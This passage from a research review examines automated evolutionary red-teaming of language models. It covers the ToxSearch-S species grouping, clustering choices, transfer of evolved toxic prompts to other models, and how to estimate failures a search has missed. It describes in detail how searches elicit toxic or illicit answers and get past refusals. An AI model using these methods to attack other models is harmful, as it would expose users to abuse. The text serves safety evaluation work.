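| | One process | Two workers | Four workers |
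|---|---|---|---|
| Median running time | 12.8 hours | 7.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Median number of species at the end | 19 | 14 | 40 |
| Lowest and highest number of species | 14 to 34 | 4 to 30 | 27 to 52 |

With four workers, the search ran 3.2 times as fast and ended with significantly more species than either of the other setups. Peak toxicity did not differ reliably. The average peak per species tended to be lower with four workers than with one process, but that difference was also not significant after correction (p = 0.079).

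The target model, the starting questions and the budget were the same throughout, so the extra species can't represent extra weaknesses in the model. Shelar and Desell acknowledge that they come from the order in which results arrive and the way the master merges them. This is a problem for the objective of *ToxSearch-S*, which can rise with the number of species even if no answer is more toxic.

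Working in parallel could also bias the search towards prompts that are quick to process. Short answers, which include many refusals, take less time to generate, so their prompts can enter the population and become parents sooner. Shelar and Desell mention this possible bias but don't measure it.

High scores were also rare in these runs. The 21 runs ended with 545 species in total, and the peaks of the ten highest-scoring species ranged from about 0.42 to 0.69. At least 11 of the runs therefore had no species with a peak above about 0.42. When only a few runs find a very productive group of prompts, the maximum over five runs depends heavily on whether those five include one of the few. That could explain how *ToxSearch-S* reached 0.73 in January but had the lowest median peak in June.

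## How the choice of distance and clustering changes the species

In June, running *ToxSearch-S* on four workers instead of one roughly doubled the number of species with the same target model. The species depend even more on how the program measures the distance between prompts and how it turns those distances into groups, which Shelar and Desell examined in November 2026. They tested all four combinations of two distances and two grouping rules, first on a fixed collection of prompts and then in live searches.

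Both distances use only the prompts' text. *ToxSearch-S* had also given the answers' scores a weight of 30 percent, but Shelar and Desell left the scores out to study the text alone.

### Comparing prompts by embedding or by implication

The first distance is the embedding distance from the background section. Two prompts count as neighbours if they are at most 0.10 apart, which requires a high cosine similarity:

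$$\frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2} \le 0.10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \cos(a,b) \ge 0.80$$

Under the June settings, a prompt could typically join a leader when their similarity was only about 0.30. At a threshold of 0.80, the two questions about baking without yeast in the earlier example would no longer be neighbours, because their similarity was 0.70. Neighbours at this threshold are usually close rewordings of each other.

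The second distance comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. An inference model reads two texts together and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Shelar and Desell run a small public model in both directions and subtract the average probability of implication from 1:

$$d_{\neg E}(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_E(p \to q) + P_E(q \to p)\big]$$

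The table compares four sentences with "The bakery opens at eight", using made-up probabilities.

| Sentence | Probability that the bakery sentence implies it | Probability that it implies the bakery sentence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight is when the bakery opens. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| The bakery opens in the morning. | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| The bakery opens at noon. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
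| Cats sleep a lot. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the two probabilities must average at least 0.90, so implication in one direction isn't enough. An embedding model would probably place the sentences about eight o'clock and noon close together because they share most of their words, but the inference distance puts them far apart. That separation could be useful in a prompt search, where changing one word can reverse a request.

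The method is harder to apply to questions, because a question makes no claim, so it is unclear what it would imply. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this kind of grouping for a model's answers in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They attached the original question to each answer before comparing them, because the word "Paris" alone doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the method was right for 92.7 percent on one question set and 95.5 percent on another.

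Prompts have no earlier question to supply the missing context, and Shelar and Desell haven't yet compared the inference model's output on prompts with human judgments. The model's Hugging Face page, *nli-deberta-v3-small*, lists SNLI and MultiNLI as its datasets. Both are general collections of sentence pairs, so the model may have been trained on few requests like those a red-teaming search produces.

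### Leaders and chains

The first grouping rule is the leader-follower method of *ToxSearch-S*, with some changes. A species now needs two prompts instead of five. Members too far from a new leader now go to an archive and can't become parents again, whereas in June they returned to the reserve pool.

A leader limits how different the members of its species can be. A similarity of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between two embeddings. Two members on opposite sides of their leader can therefore be at most about 74 degrees apart, which is an embedding distance of 0.36.

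The second rule has no leaders and is an incremental version of DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that supplied the cluster counts in June. A prompt is a core prompt if enough prompts, including itself, lie within the threshold distance of it. Core prompts within that distance of each other belong to the same species, and any other prompt within that distance of a core prompt joins its species. The rest stay in the reserve pool.

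DBSCAN can put two distant prompts in the same species if a chain of nearby prompts connects them. Suppose prompt A asks how to bake bread at home, B asks how to bake bread to sell at a market, and C asks how to get a market stall. A is near B and B is near C, but A is far from C. If B is a core prompt, DBSCAN puts all three in one species. Under the leader rule, C would not join A's species if A were the leader.

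A chain can also continue from C to prompts about trading licences and then taxes. Each link can turn the embedding by up to 37 degrees. After two links, the ends can be up to 0.36 apart, which is also the limit for two members of a leader's species. After three links, they can be about 0.68 apart, farther than two typical starting questions in the June study, which were 0.43 apart.

In a live search, a single new prompt can link two species and merge them. The program never deletes a prompt from its DBSCAN records, so the species can't separate again.

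If judgments of mutual implication were perfect, chains wouldn't group prompts with different meanings, because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues use this rule to avoid comparing every pair of answers, but an inference model's estimates don't always follow it. Shelar and Desell checked 20,000 random sets of three prompts for cases where the direct distance between two was longer than a detour through the third. For the inference distance, this happened in only 0.34 percent of the comparisons. In the worst case, the direct distance exceeded the detour by 0.845. Since this distance can't exceed 1, the two prompts were at least 0.845 apart, while the detour between them was at most 0.155 long.

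The low failure rate is weak evidence that chains rarely connect unrelated prompts. Only 0.26 percent of all pairs were neighbours under the inference distance, so almost none of the random sets contained two links of a chain. Testing only sets in which A and C are both neighbours of B would show how often chains connect unrelated prompts.

### Sorting the same 3,139 prompts

Shelar and Desell collected 3,139 different prompts from five earlier runs of *ToxSearch-S* and sorted them into species with each combination of distance and clustering method. The prompts were the same every time, so only the sorting could change the result.

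To measure topic coherence, the researchers traced each prompt's parents back to a starting question. They also used MPNet, another embedding model, to find the starting question most similar to each prompt, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand. The off-topic rate is the percentage of prompts assigned to a species that don't match its topic.

| Distance and grouping rule | Species | Prompts in no species | Largest species' share of assigned prompts | Off-topic rate |
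|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with leaders | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings with chains | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Inference with leaders | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Inference with chains | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

The inference distance with chains put 96 percent of the assigned prompts into one species. That species explains most of the 80.6 percent off-topic rate, because a group that contains nearly all the prompts can't match a single topic.

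The two combinations with leaders give clearer evidence about the distances. Inference with leaders produced smaller species, averaging about three prompts compared with six for embeddings. A smaller species can hold fewer topics, yet the off-topic rate was 47 times as high with inference as with embeddings. Even without chains, the inference model sometimes classifies prompts on different subjects as equivalent.

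MPNet isn't an entirely independent check on species formed with MiniLM. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, both belong to a family of models trained on all the available training data, more than a billion text pairs. The two models may share some errors, which would make the MiniLM species look more coherent than they are. But tracing parents doesn't depend on either model, and shared errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 1.7 and 80.6 percent.

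#### The same number of neighbours, different species

At the threshold of 0.10, fewer pairs of prompts were neighbours under the inference distance than under the embedding distance, so a larger number of neighbours does not explain why the inference distance produced one giant species. Shelar and Desell also raised the inference threshold to 0.30, where 0.46 percent of all pairs (about 23,000) were neighbours, close to the 0.49 percent (about 24,000) for embeddings at 0.10.

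When both distances were used with chains and the same minimum of two prompts for a core, the largest species still held 96 percent of the assigned prompts with the inference distance and 14 percent with the embedding distance. So the difference must come from which prompts count as neighbours under each distance. A species stays small if its links only connect rewordings of one question, but a few links between prompts on different subjects are enough to join whole species.

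### From one species to 488

Chains can produce a giant species with embeddings too, if the threshold is looser. The next table gives the number of species at several thresholds, with the largest species' share of the assigned prompts in brackets. Both columns for chains use a minimum of two prompts for a core.

| Threshold | Embeddings with leaders | Embeddings with chains | Inference with chains |
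|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 325 (4%) | 237 (9%) | 107 (83%) |
| 0.10 | 356 (6%) | 167 (14%) | 86 (88%) |
| 0.15 | 333 (7%) | 83 (54%) | 66 (91%) |
| 0.20 | 265 (8%) | 20 (96%) | 58 (93%) |
| 0.30 | 123 (10%) | 1 (100%) | 41 (96%) |

For embeddings with chains, the largest species jumps from 14 percent of the assigned prompts at a threshold of 0.10 to 96 percent at 0.20. With the leader rule, the largest species holds 8 percent at 0.20, because a leader's species can't extend through a series of neighbours. For inference with chains, the largest species holds at least 83 percent of the assigned prompts at every tested setting.

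Depending on the settings, the same 3,139 prompts formed from 1 to 488 species. A species count therefore depends on more than the target model, and two counts are comparable only if they come from the same distance, grouping rule and threshold. The order of sorting can also change the count. With inference, chains and a minimum of five prompts for a core, adding the prompts one at a time gave 10 species and sorting them all at once gave 13, although the two groupings were almost identical.

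This also weakens the evidence from June that *ToxSearch-S* finds more kinds of prompt than RainbowPlus. In that study, Shelar and Desell counted clusters using DBSCAN with a radius of 0.25 in plain cosine distance, which is twice the embedding distance used in November. On the November scale, the radius is 0.125, which falls between 0.10, where the archive had many separate species, and 0.15, where one species held more than half of the assigned prompts.

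The June clusters came from only 50 prompts per run, so long chains were less likely than in an archive of 3,139. Still, a slightly different radius could change how many clusters each method gets. Finding another prompt can even lower the count if that prompt links two clusters. Repeating the June comparison at several radii would show whether *ToxSearch-S* keeps its lead.

### Fitness in the live searches

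Shelar and Desell then ran each combination, as well as *ToxSearch* without species, ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. Every run started from the same 50 questions. Llama 3.1 8B was both the prompt generator and the target model. Fitness was OpenAI's "illicit" score, which concerns advice on breaking the law rather than rudeness.

The main outcome is the average fitness of the 50 highest-scoring prompts in a run. This average depends less on one lucky answer than the highest fitness does, but it still uses only the highest of 2,000 single scores. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

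| Configuration | Top-50 fitness | Species | Largest species' share of assigned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with leaders | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embeddings with chains | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Inference with leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Inference with chains | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – |

Chains had a higher median than leaders under both distances, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. The estimated difference was 0.050 for embeddings (95 percent interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 for inference (−0.004 to 0.315), and both intervals include zero. These estimates are probably differences between averages over the runs, because they don't match the gaps between the medians in the table, which are 0.11 and 0.17.

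All four versions with species had a higher median than the search without them. This is the best result for species since January, but Shelar and Desell give no interval for it. If all five configurations were equally good, the one without species would come last one time in five by chance. The median without species was only 0.03 below that of inference with leaders. The larger gap of 0.20 to the two versions with chains may be real, but species didn't necessarily cause it.

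#### The highest fitness with almost no species

Inference with chains tied for the highest median fitness even though it typically ended with two species, one of which held nearly all the assigned prompts. In four of the ten runs, a single species held all of them. Keeping many species apart therefore can't explain this configuration's high scores.

The versions with chains may have done better because they kept more potential parents. They have no archive or size limit, and a prompt stays available as a parent unless its species freezes. The versions with leaders cap each species at 25 members, and a typical run ended with 17 to 21 percent of its prompts in the archive. *ToxSearch*, the search without species, draws its parents from the elites in this experiment.

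Freezing, which stops a stalled species from supplying parents, could matter too. If the giant species freezes, the search must take most or all of its parents from the reserve pool, which held about 32 percent of the prompts at the end of a typical run. The search could then concentrate on a small set of productive prompts outside any species. Shelar and Desell don't report how often this happened.

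They acknowledge that the experiment compares complete configurations, not grouping rules alone. The configurations also differed in the minimum number of prompts needed for a core, which was two for embeddings and five for inference. They propose a fairer test in which every version uses the same minimum, size limit and rules for keeping prompts and choosing parents, so that only the grouping changes.

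The November results don't support Shelar's January claim that species help only when they are semantically coherent, at least for fitness, since the setup with the least coherent species tied for the highest median fitness. Coherence was more clearly connected to the range of subjects among the high scorers.

### How many subjects reached high fitness

Shelar and Desell looked at the prompts with a fitness between 0.9 and 1.0 and labelled their topics by the starting questions. Embeddings with chains had 21 species whose best prompt was in this range, and they covered 20 topics. Inference with chains had 70 unassigned prompts in this range, but they covered only seven topics. Of these prompts, 34 were associated with one starting question, about an attack on databases.

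The counts of 21 and 70 aren't directly comparable, because a species counts once however many members it has, while each unassigned prompt counts separately. Embeddings do better on the number of topics, which is a more informative measure. In one run that Shelar and Desell inspected, the high-scoring prompts left unassigned under the inference distance were paraphrases of two starting questions. The inference distance with chains had therefore grouped prompts on different subjects while leaving some rewordings of the same question ungrouped.

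The 20 topics appear to be counted across all ten runs, so a tester with one run would get only about two such species. In a typical run, embeddings with chains produced 55 species, but only three had a prompt that scored at least 0.8. The typical count was two for either version with leaders and one for inference with chains.

The species count is a poor guide to both fitness and useful variety. Embeddings with leaders had the most species of any configuration (89), but embeddings with chains had higher median fitness and more species that reached 0.8. A more useful count would include only species above a stated score and merge those that cover the same subject.

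#### Variety among the top 50

The average distance between the 50 highest-scoring prompts, measured with MPNet, fell during the search in every configuration. Some decline was almost inevitable, because after the first 50 evaluations the top 50 are the starting questions, which Shelar and Desell drew from four datasets. Any search that improves on them replaces varied questions with descendants of the more successful ones.

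Neither grouping rule consistently slowed the decline. With embeddings, chains ended with 0.049 more variety than leaders. With inference, they ended with 0.023 less. Both intervals again included zero. Configurations with more species didn't reliably have more varied top prompts. One species may contribute no prompts to the top 50, while another may contribute many.

Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness, species sizes, the variety of the top prompts and the topics covered, instead of relying on a species count. But the topic count also depends on their choice of starting questions, because they label every prompt with one of those questions. All 50 runs began with the same questions and tested the same model, so the intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs. Different questions or another target model could change which combination does best.

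## What a search result shows about a model's weaknesses

The starting questions and target model also limit what a search can show about that model. A tester with a high-scoring prompt might make any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a search usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The model can give a toxic answer | One answer that people confirm is toxic | Candidates for people to check |
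| The failure recurs | Many answers to the same prompt | One answer per prompt |
| The failure is common in ordinary use | A random sample of what users ask | Prompts selected for their scores |
| Model A is safer than model B | A test that favours neither model | A search against one model |
| No other failures remain | More than any finite test can provide | A list of the failures it found |

### Whether a failure exists and recurs

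One confirmed toxic answer shows that a model can fail under the version and settings tested, however the tester found the prompt. *ToxSearch* lacks this confirmation because no one rated its answers. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an expert audit of a sample of its results to estimate how many are false alarms. It also reports a reproducibility rate, which measures whether a failure can be triggered again in independent trials.

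A more detailed measure comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a given behaviour:

$$p(x) = P\big(B(o) = 1 \mid x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $o$ is a randomly sampled answer, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For toxicity, a tester would have to choose a cut-off, such as a score of 0.5.

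Repeating a prompt a few times gives only a rough estimate of its elicitation probability. If three of ten answers are toxic, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. With 30 toxic answers out of 100, it narrows to between 21 and 40 percent. If all ten answers are harmless, the true probability could still be as high as 26 percent, because a prompt with that probability has a 5 percent chance of producing ten harmless answers in a row.

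All ten *ToxSearch* runs scored the same 100 starting questions, so their records may already contain ten scores for each question. The spread of those ten scores would show how much chance affects a single score, at least for those questions, without new tests.

### How common a failure is in ordinary use

A failure that recurs may still affect very few users. Suppose an evolved prompt draws a toxic answer half the time, but users type something like it only once a year. Suppose also that an ordinary question draws a toxic answer once in 10,000 attempts, and users ask it a million times a day. The ordinary question causes about 100 toxic answers a day, but a search that ranks prompts by score would rank the evolved prompt far higher.

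Jones and colleagues object that an optimiser searching for rare behaviours can find failures that are too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kinds of prompt or gets stuck.

To estimate frequency, a tester needs prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. A few thousand may not be enough, because a popular product handles billions of requests a day and rare failures add up. If 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is

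$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10{,}000} (1 - p_i) = 1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

even though none of the prompts is risky by itself.

The forecasting method estimates how bad the worst prompts will be in a much larger sample. It first converts each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest prompts, the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $Q(n)$, follows a straight line:

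$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The researchers fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test sample and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. The table shows an invented case in which the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
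| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

In the main test, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked two Claude models and their base versions for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

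Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The researchers tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, so extending the line to billions of prompts is still an extrapolation.

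The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Evolved prompts don't meet this condition, because the search changes them in response to the model's answers. A tester could instead apply the method to a random sample of users' prompts, but failures are so rare that most of the answers a classifier flagged would probably be false alarms.

### Trying 437 prompts on six other models

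Shelar and Desell tested whether prompts evolved against one model also elicit toxic answers from others. They collected the 437 elite prompts from ten runs of *ToxSearch* against Llama 3.1 8B, sent each prompt once to six other models, and scored the answers with Perspective.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the source) | 0.342 | 0.333 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0% |
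| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 0.218 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 0.199 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 0.130 | 43.9% |

The published results list Llama 3.2 1B twice, with means of 0.158 and 0.193, and give no mean for Llama 3.2 3B. Shelar and Desell later write that the 3B model had the lowest mean, so the table assigns 0.158 to that model.

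The mean scores on the six models are 30 to 54 percent below the source model's. The highest score on each model ranged from 0.399 to 0.543, so at least one model gave an answer that Perspective rates as more likely toxic than not, and at least one gave no such answer. Some of the prompts evidently get fairly toxic answers from models that played no part in the search. But Shelar and Desell report no scores for the original 100 questions on these models, so it is unclear whether evolution made the prompts any more effective on them.

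#### Why the drop looks larger than it is

Shelar and Desell don't describe retesting the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. The source mean of 0.342 appears to come from the original scores that made these prompts elites. That would inflate the mean, because selection favours prompts whose answers scored high by chance. The other models' scores come from fresh answers, so they don't have this selection bias.

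The spread of the scores also suggests that the source model was not retested. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.050, compared with 0.089 to 0.121 for the other models. Selection would explain the difference, because it removes low scores. The lowest recorded source score is 0.279, and 437 new answers would almost certainly have included some that scored lower.

If the researchers had treated Llama 3.1 8B as a seventh model and sent it the prompts again, its mean would probably have fallen too. If it had fallen to 0.28, for example, the drop would be 14 percent instead of 30 for Qwen, and 44 percent instead of 54 for Llama 3.2 3B. The rest of each published drop would have nothing to do with differences between models. A retest would need only 437 more answers, the same number that each of the other models gave.

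#### Did prompts transfer best within the Llama family?

In Shelar and Desell's results, the two Llama 3.2 models refused far more often than the other models, and Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest mean and median toxicity scores. Shelar and Desell describe the Llama 3.2 models as the most resistant in their abstract and results section. But in their introduction and conclusion, they say that the prompts transferred most strongly to other Llama models, which their results don't support.

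That description fits the 3B model better than the 1B model. Llama 3.2 1B had a slightly higher mean than Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma 2 9B, and the second-highest median of the six models. Only its refusal rate placed it among the most resistant models.

Shelar and Desell suggest that the Llama 3.2 models resisted partly by refusing and partly by giving less toxic answers when they didn't refuse. The published averages give little support for the second part. A model's mean combines refusals with other answers, so if refusals make up a share $r$ of the total and score $s_r$ on average, the other answers have a mean of

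$$s_a = \frac{\bar{s} - r\,s_r}{1 - r}$$

If refusals scored 0.05 on average, the other answers from both Llama 3.2 models would average about 0.24, the same as Qwen's. If refusals scored 0.10, the averages would be 0.20 for the 3B model and 0.23 for the 1B model, still above the overall means for Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma 2 9B. Shelar and Desell could settle the question by averaging the scores of only the answers that weren't refusals.

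### What a fair comparison of two models requires

The transfer test can't show that the other six models are safer than Llama 3.1 8B. Over 50 generations, the search kept prompts because they worked on Llama 3.1 8B, so it could adapt only to that model's weaknesses. A search against Qwen might find prompts that score higher on Qwen than on Llama 3.1 8B.

Comparing the six models with each other is fairer, because the search didn't select prompts for their scores on any of them. If the 437 prompts were independent, each mean would have a standard error of about 0.005, and the gap of 0.032 between Qwen and Mistral would be too large to attribute to chance. But many of the prompts are related, so the real uncertainty is greater. The ranking also applies only to prompts that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, and gives little information about each model's own weak points.

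A better design would run the same search several times against each model, with the same prompt generator, classifier and evaluation budget. Testers would then try the prompts from all the searches on every model. If model A gave less toxic answers than model B both to prompts evolved against A and to prompts evolved against B, that would be much stronger evidence that A is less prone to toxic answers.

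*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* ran separate searches on three commercial models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's peak score of 0.4 is therefore better evidence of a difference between the models than a transfer test would provide, although the search might have suited the other two models better.

A single ranking may also hide a tradeoff between models. Llama 3.2 3B refused 44 percent of the prompts, while Qwen refused none. If the answers they did give are about equally toxic, Llama exposes users to less abuse. But it may also refuse more harmless questions, which the transfer test didn't measure.

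### How the test setup limits the findings

All ten *ToxSearch* runs started from the same questions, about 4 percent of the available pool, so their agreement shows only that the search behaves consistently from those questions. Starting from other questions might reveal other weaknesses. Topic coverage in the November study also depends on its starting questions.

The operators restrict the search too. The program counts any generated prompt that isn't a question as invalid. One operator translates prompts into Hindi but translates them back before the target model sees them. The search can't find failures that appear only in other languages, in response to statements or commands, or after several turns of conversation. Shelar and Desell list other languages and other forms of prompt as future work.

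The search can also miss a weakness that the model has if reaching it takes more changes than the budget of 1,000 prompts allows.

*ToxSearch* targeted a heavily compressed model, whose weights were rounded to about three bits each instead of the usual 16 to save memory. Rounding can change which token is most probable, and therefore whether the model refuses. The June and November studies used a less compressed version, with about eight bits per weight. No experiment compared either version with the original, so compression may have caused some of the failures.

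Shelar and Desell also ran the target without a system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually place before a conversation, to see how the model answers without extra instructions. That is a reasonable way to study a model by itself, but a chatbot built on it would normally have a system prompt and might also filter its inputs and outputs. A system prompt might prevent many toxic answers by asking for politeness, or cause more by giving the chatbot a rude character. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for one experiment because each one could make unwanted behaviour more likely.

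None of these studies reports results for a 2026 frontier model. Shelar and Desell targeted only Llama 3.1 8B in their searches, which they name as a limitation. The three commercial models in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* all date from 2024 or early 2025. The search method could still work on newer models, but testers would have to run it again to learn where those models fail.

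### Estimating what a test has missed

No finite set of tests can prove that a model has no other failures. Software testers have the same problem, and some of them estimate what remains from how often they still find something new.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed this idea from ecology. He studied fuzzing, which means feeding software millions of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. He treated each input like an animal caught in a survey and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He used these species for counting and, unlike those in *ToxSearch-S*, they don't determine which inputs become parents.

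The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input belongs to a species the tester hasn't seen:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs so far and $f_1$ is the number of singletons, the species seen exactly once. If the inputs arrived in a random order, each is equally likely to be last. The last input was a discovery only if no earlier input belonged to its species, which makes that species a singleton. The chance of this is $f_1/n$.

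Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a program that reads images. He defined a species as a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

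AFL had found no crashes, so a crash would have been a new species. The Good-Turing figure is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. After 24 hours, the fuzzer would need about 1.3 million more inputs to find one new path, so a tester might reasonably stop.

The last row uses another formula from ecology, which estimates the number of unseen species as about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, $f_2$ was 70, which gives $447^2/140$, or about 1,427 undiscovered paths. Adding the 4,944 paths already found gives an estimated total of 6,371. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was probably about 18 percent too high.

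A Good-Turing estimate is more reliable on average than for any particular test, because it can't be used to identify which tests found everything. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) simulated software with 20 bugs that users encountered 100 times in total. Users encountered every bug in about 89 percent of the simulations, yet the estimated probability that the next encounter would be with an undiscovered bug averaged about 0.006 across all the simulations. The paper presents this as evidence that the estimate is cautious. But if the 20 bugs were equally common, each bug missed in the other 11 percent of simulations would account for 5 percent of future encounters, so the true average would also be close to 0.006.

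#### Applying the estimate to toxic answers

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 prompts at random from a fixed prompt generator and sorts the toxic answers into 12 kinds, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt produces a new kind is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, so the tester should expect one new kind per 200 prompts at first. If none of the answers were toxic, the estimate would be zero, but a rate of toxic answers of up to 0.3 percent would still be consistent with the result at the 95 percent confidence level.

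The result depends on what counts as a kind. Linking prompts in chains by Shelar and Desell's embedding distance left some of the 3,139 prompts in their November archive without neighbours. Counting each of these as a kind with one member gives very different estimates at different thresholds.

| Distance threshold | Prompts without neighbours | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 0.48 |
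| 0.10 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | Less than 0.5% | Close to 0 |

Depending on the threshold, the same archive could therefore suggest that either about half of new prompts or almost none would be of an unseen kind. These figures only illustrate the threshold's effect, because an evolved archive isn't a random sample and the researchers had removed duplicates from it.

Species are more clearly defined in fuzzing than in prompt searches, because testers can record which code each input runs. The bound on crashes also relies on counting any crash as a new species. Grouping prompts by their text doesn't guarantee that a new kind of failure will count as a new species, since a prompt from a familiar group can draw a new kind of toxic answer. Testers who want to estimate unseen failures should group the answers instead.

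*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a related estimator to language models' knowledge rather than their failures. It counts how many items of knowledge appear once, twice and so on in a model's answers, and uses those counts to estimate how many new items further queries would reveal.

### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

The argument for the Good-Turing estimate requires that the inputs could have arrived in any order, which isn't true of an evolutionary search because later prompts descend from earlier ones that scored well.

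Suppose a search begins with 200 random prompts and finds ten kinds of toxic answer, each seen once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next random prompt reveals a new kind is 10/200, or 5 percent. The search then tests 800 rewordings of one successful prompt, and all of them produce the same kind of toxic answer, one already seen. Only nine kinds have now been seen exactly once, so the estimate falls to 9/1,000, or 0.9 percent. This drop comes from repeatedly rewording one prompt, so it isn't evidence that the model has few undiscovered weaknesses.

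The estimate can also be too low. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises during an adaptive campaign, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that reached new code. In a toxicity search, a prompt that finally gets past a refusal can lead to a whole group of failures that random sampling would almost never reach. An estimate made just before the search found that prompt would be much too low.

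Such a jump occurred in Böhme's 2018 experiment. Ten minutes into the campaign, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. Extrapolation predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3 percent. Böhme attributes the jump to adaptive sampling. Most of his other predictions were within one percentage point, so the bias doesn't always cause a large error.

Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators for adaptive campaigns in 2021, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of the most code a modern fuzzer can reach. Fuzzers also run millions of inputs, so a correction that works well for fuzzers might not work for a toxicity search with 1,000 or 2,000 prompts.

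Even an unbiased estimate would cover only what the search can generate. Böhme makes this point about AFL, whose results apply only to inputs it can build from its starting files and mutation operators. An estimate for *ToxSearch* would apply only to questions that its 12 operators can derive from 100 starting questions. If the estimate of unseen failures were zero, long conversations and most other uses of the model would still be untested.

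A tester can avoid the adaptive bias by keeping a random sample of prompts separate from the search. The Good-Turing estimate then applies to the random sample, and the search looks for failures that random sampling is unlikely to reach. If the search finds kinds of toxic answer that the sample missed, the tester should report them separately instead of adding them to the singleton count.
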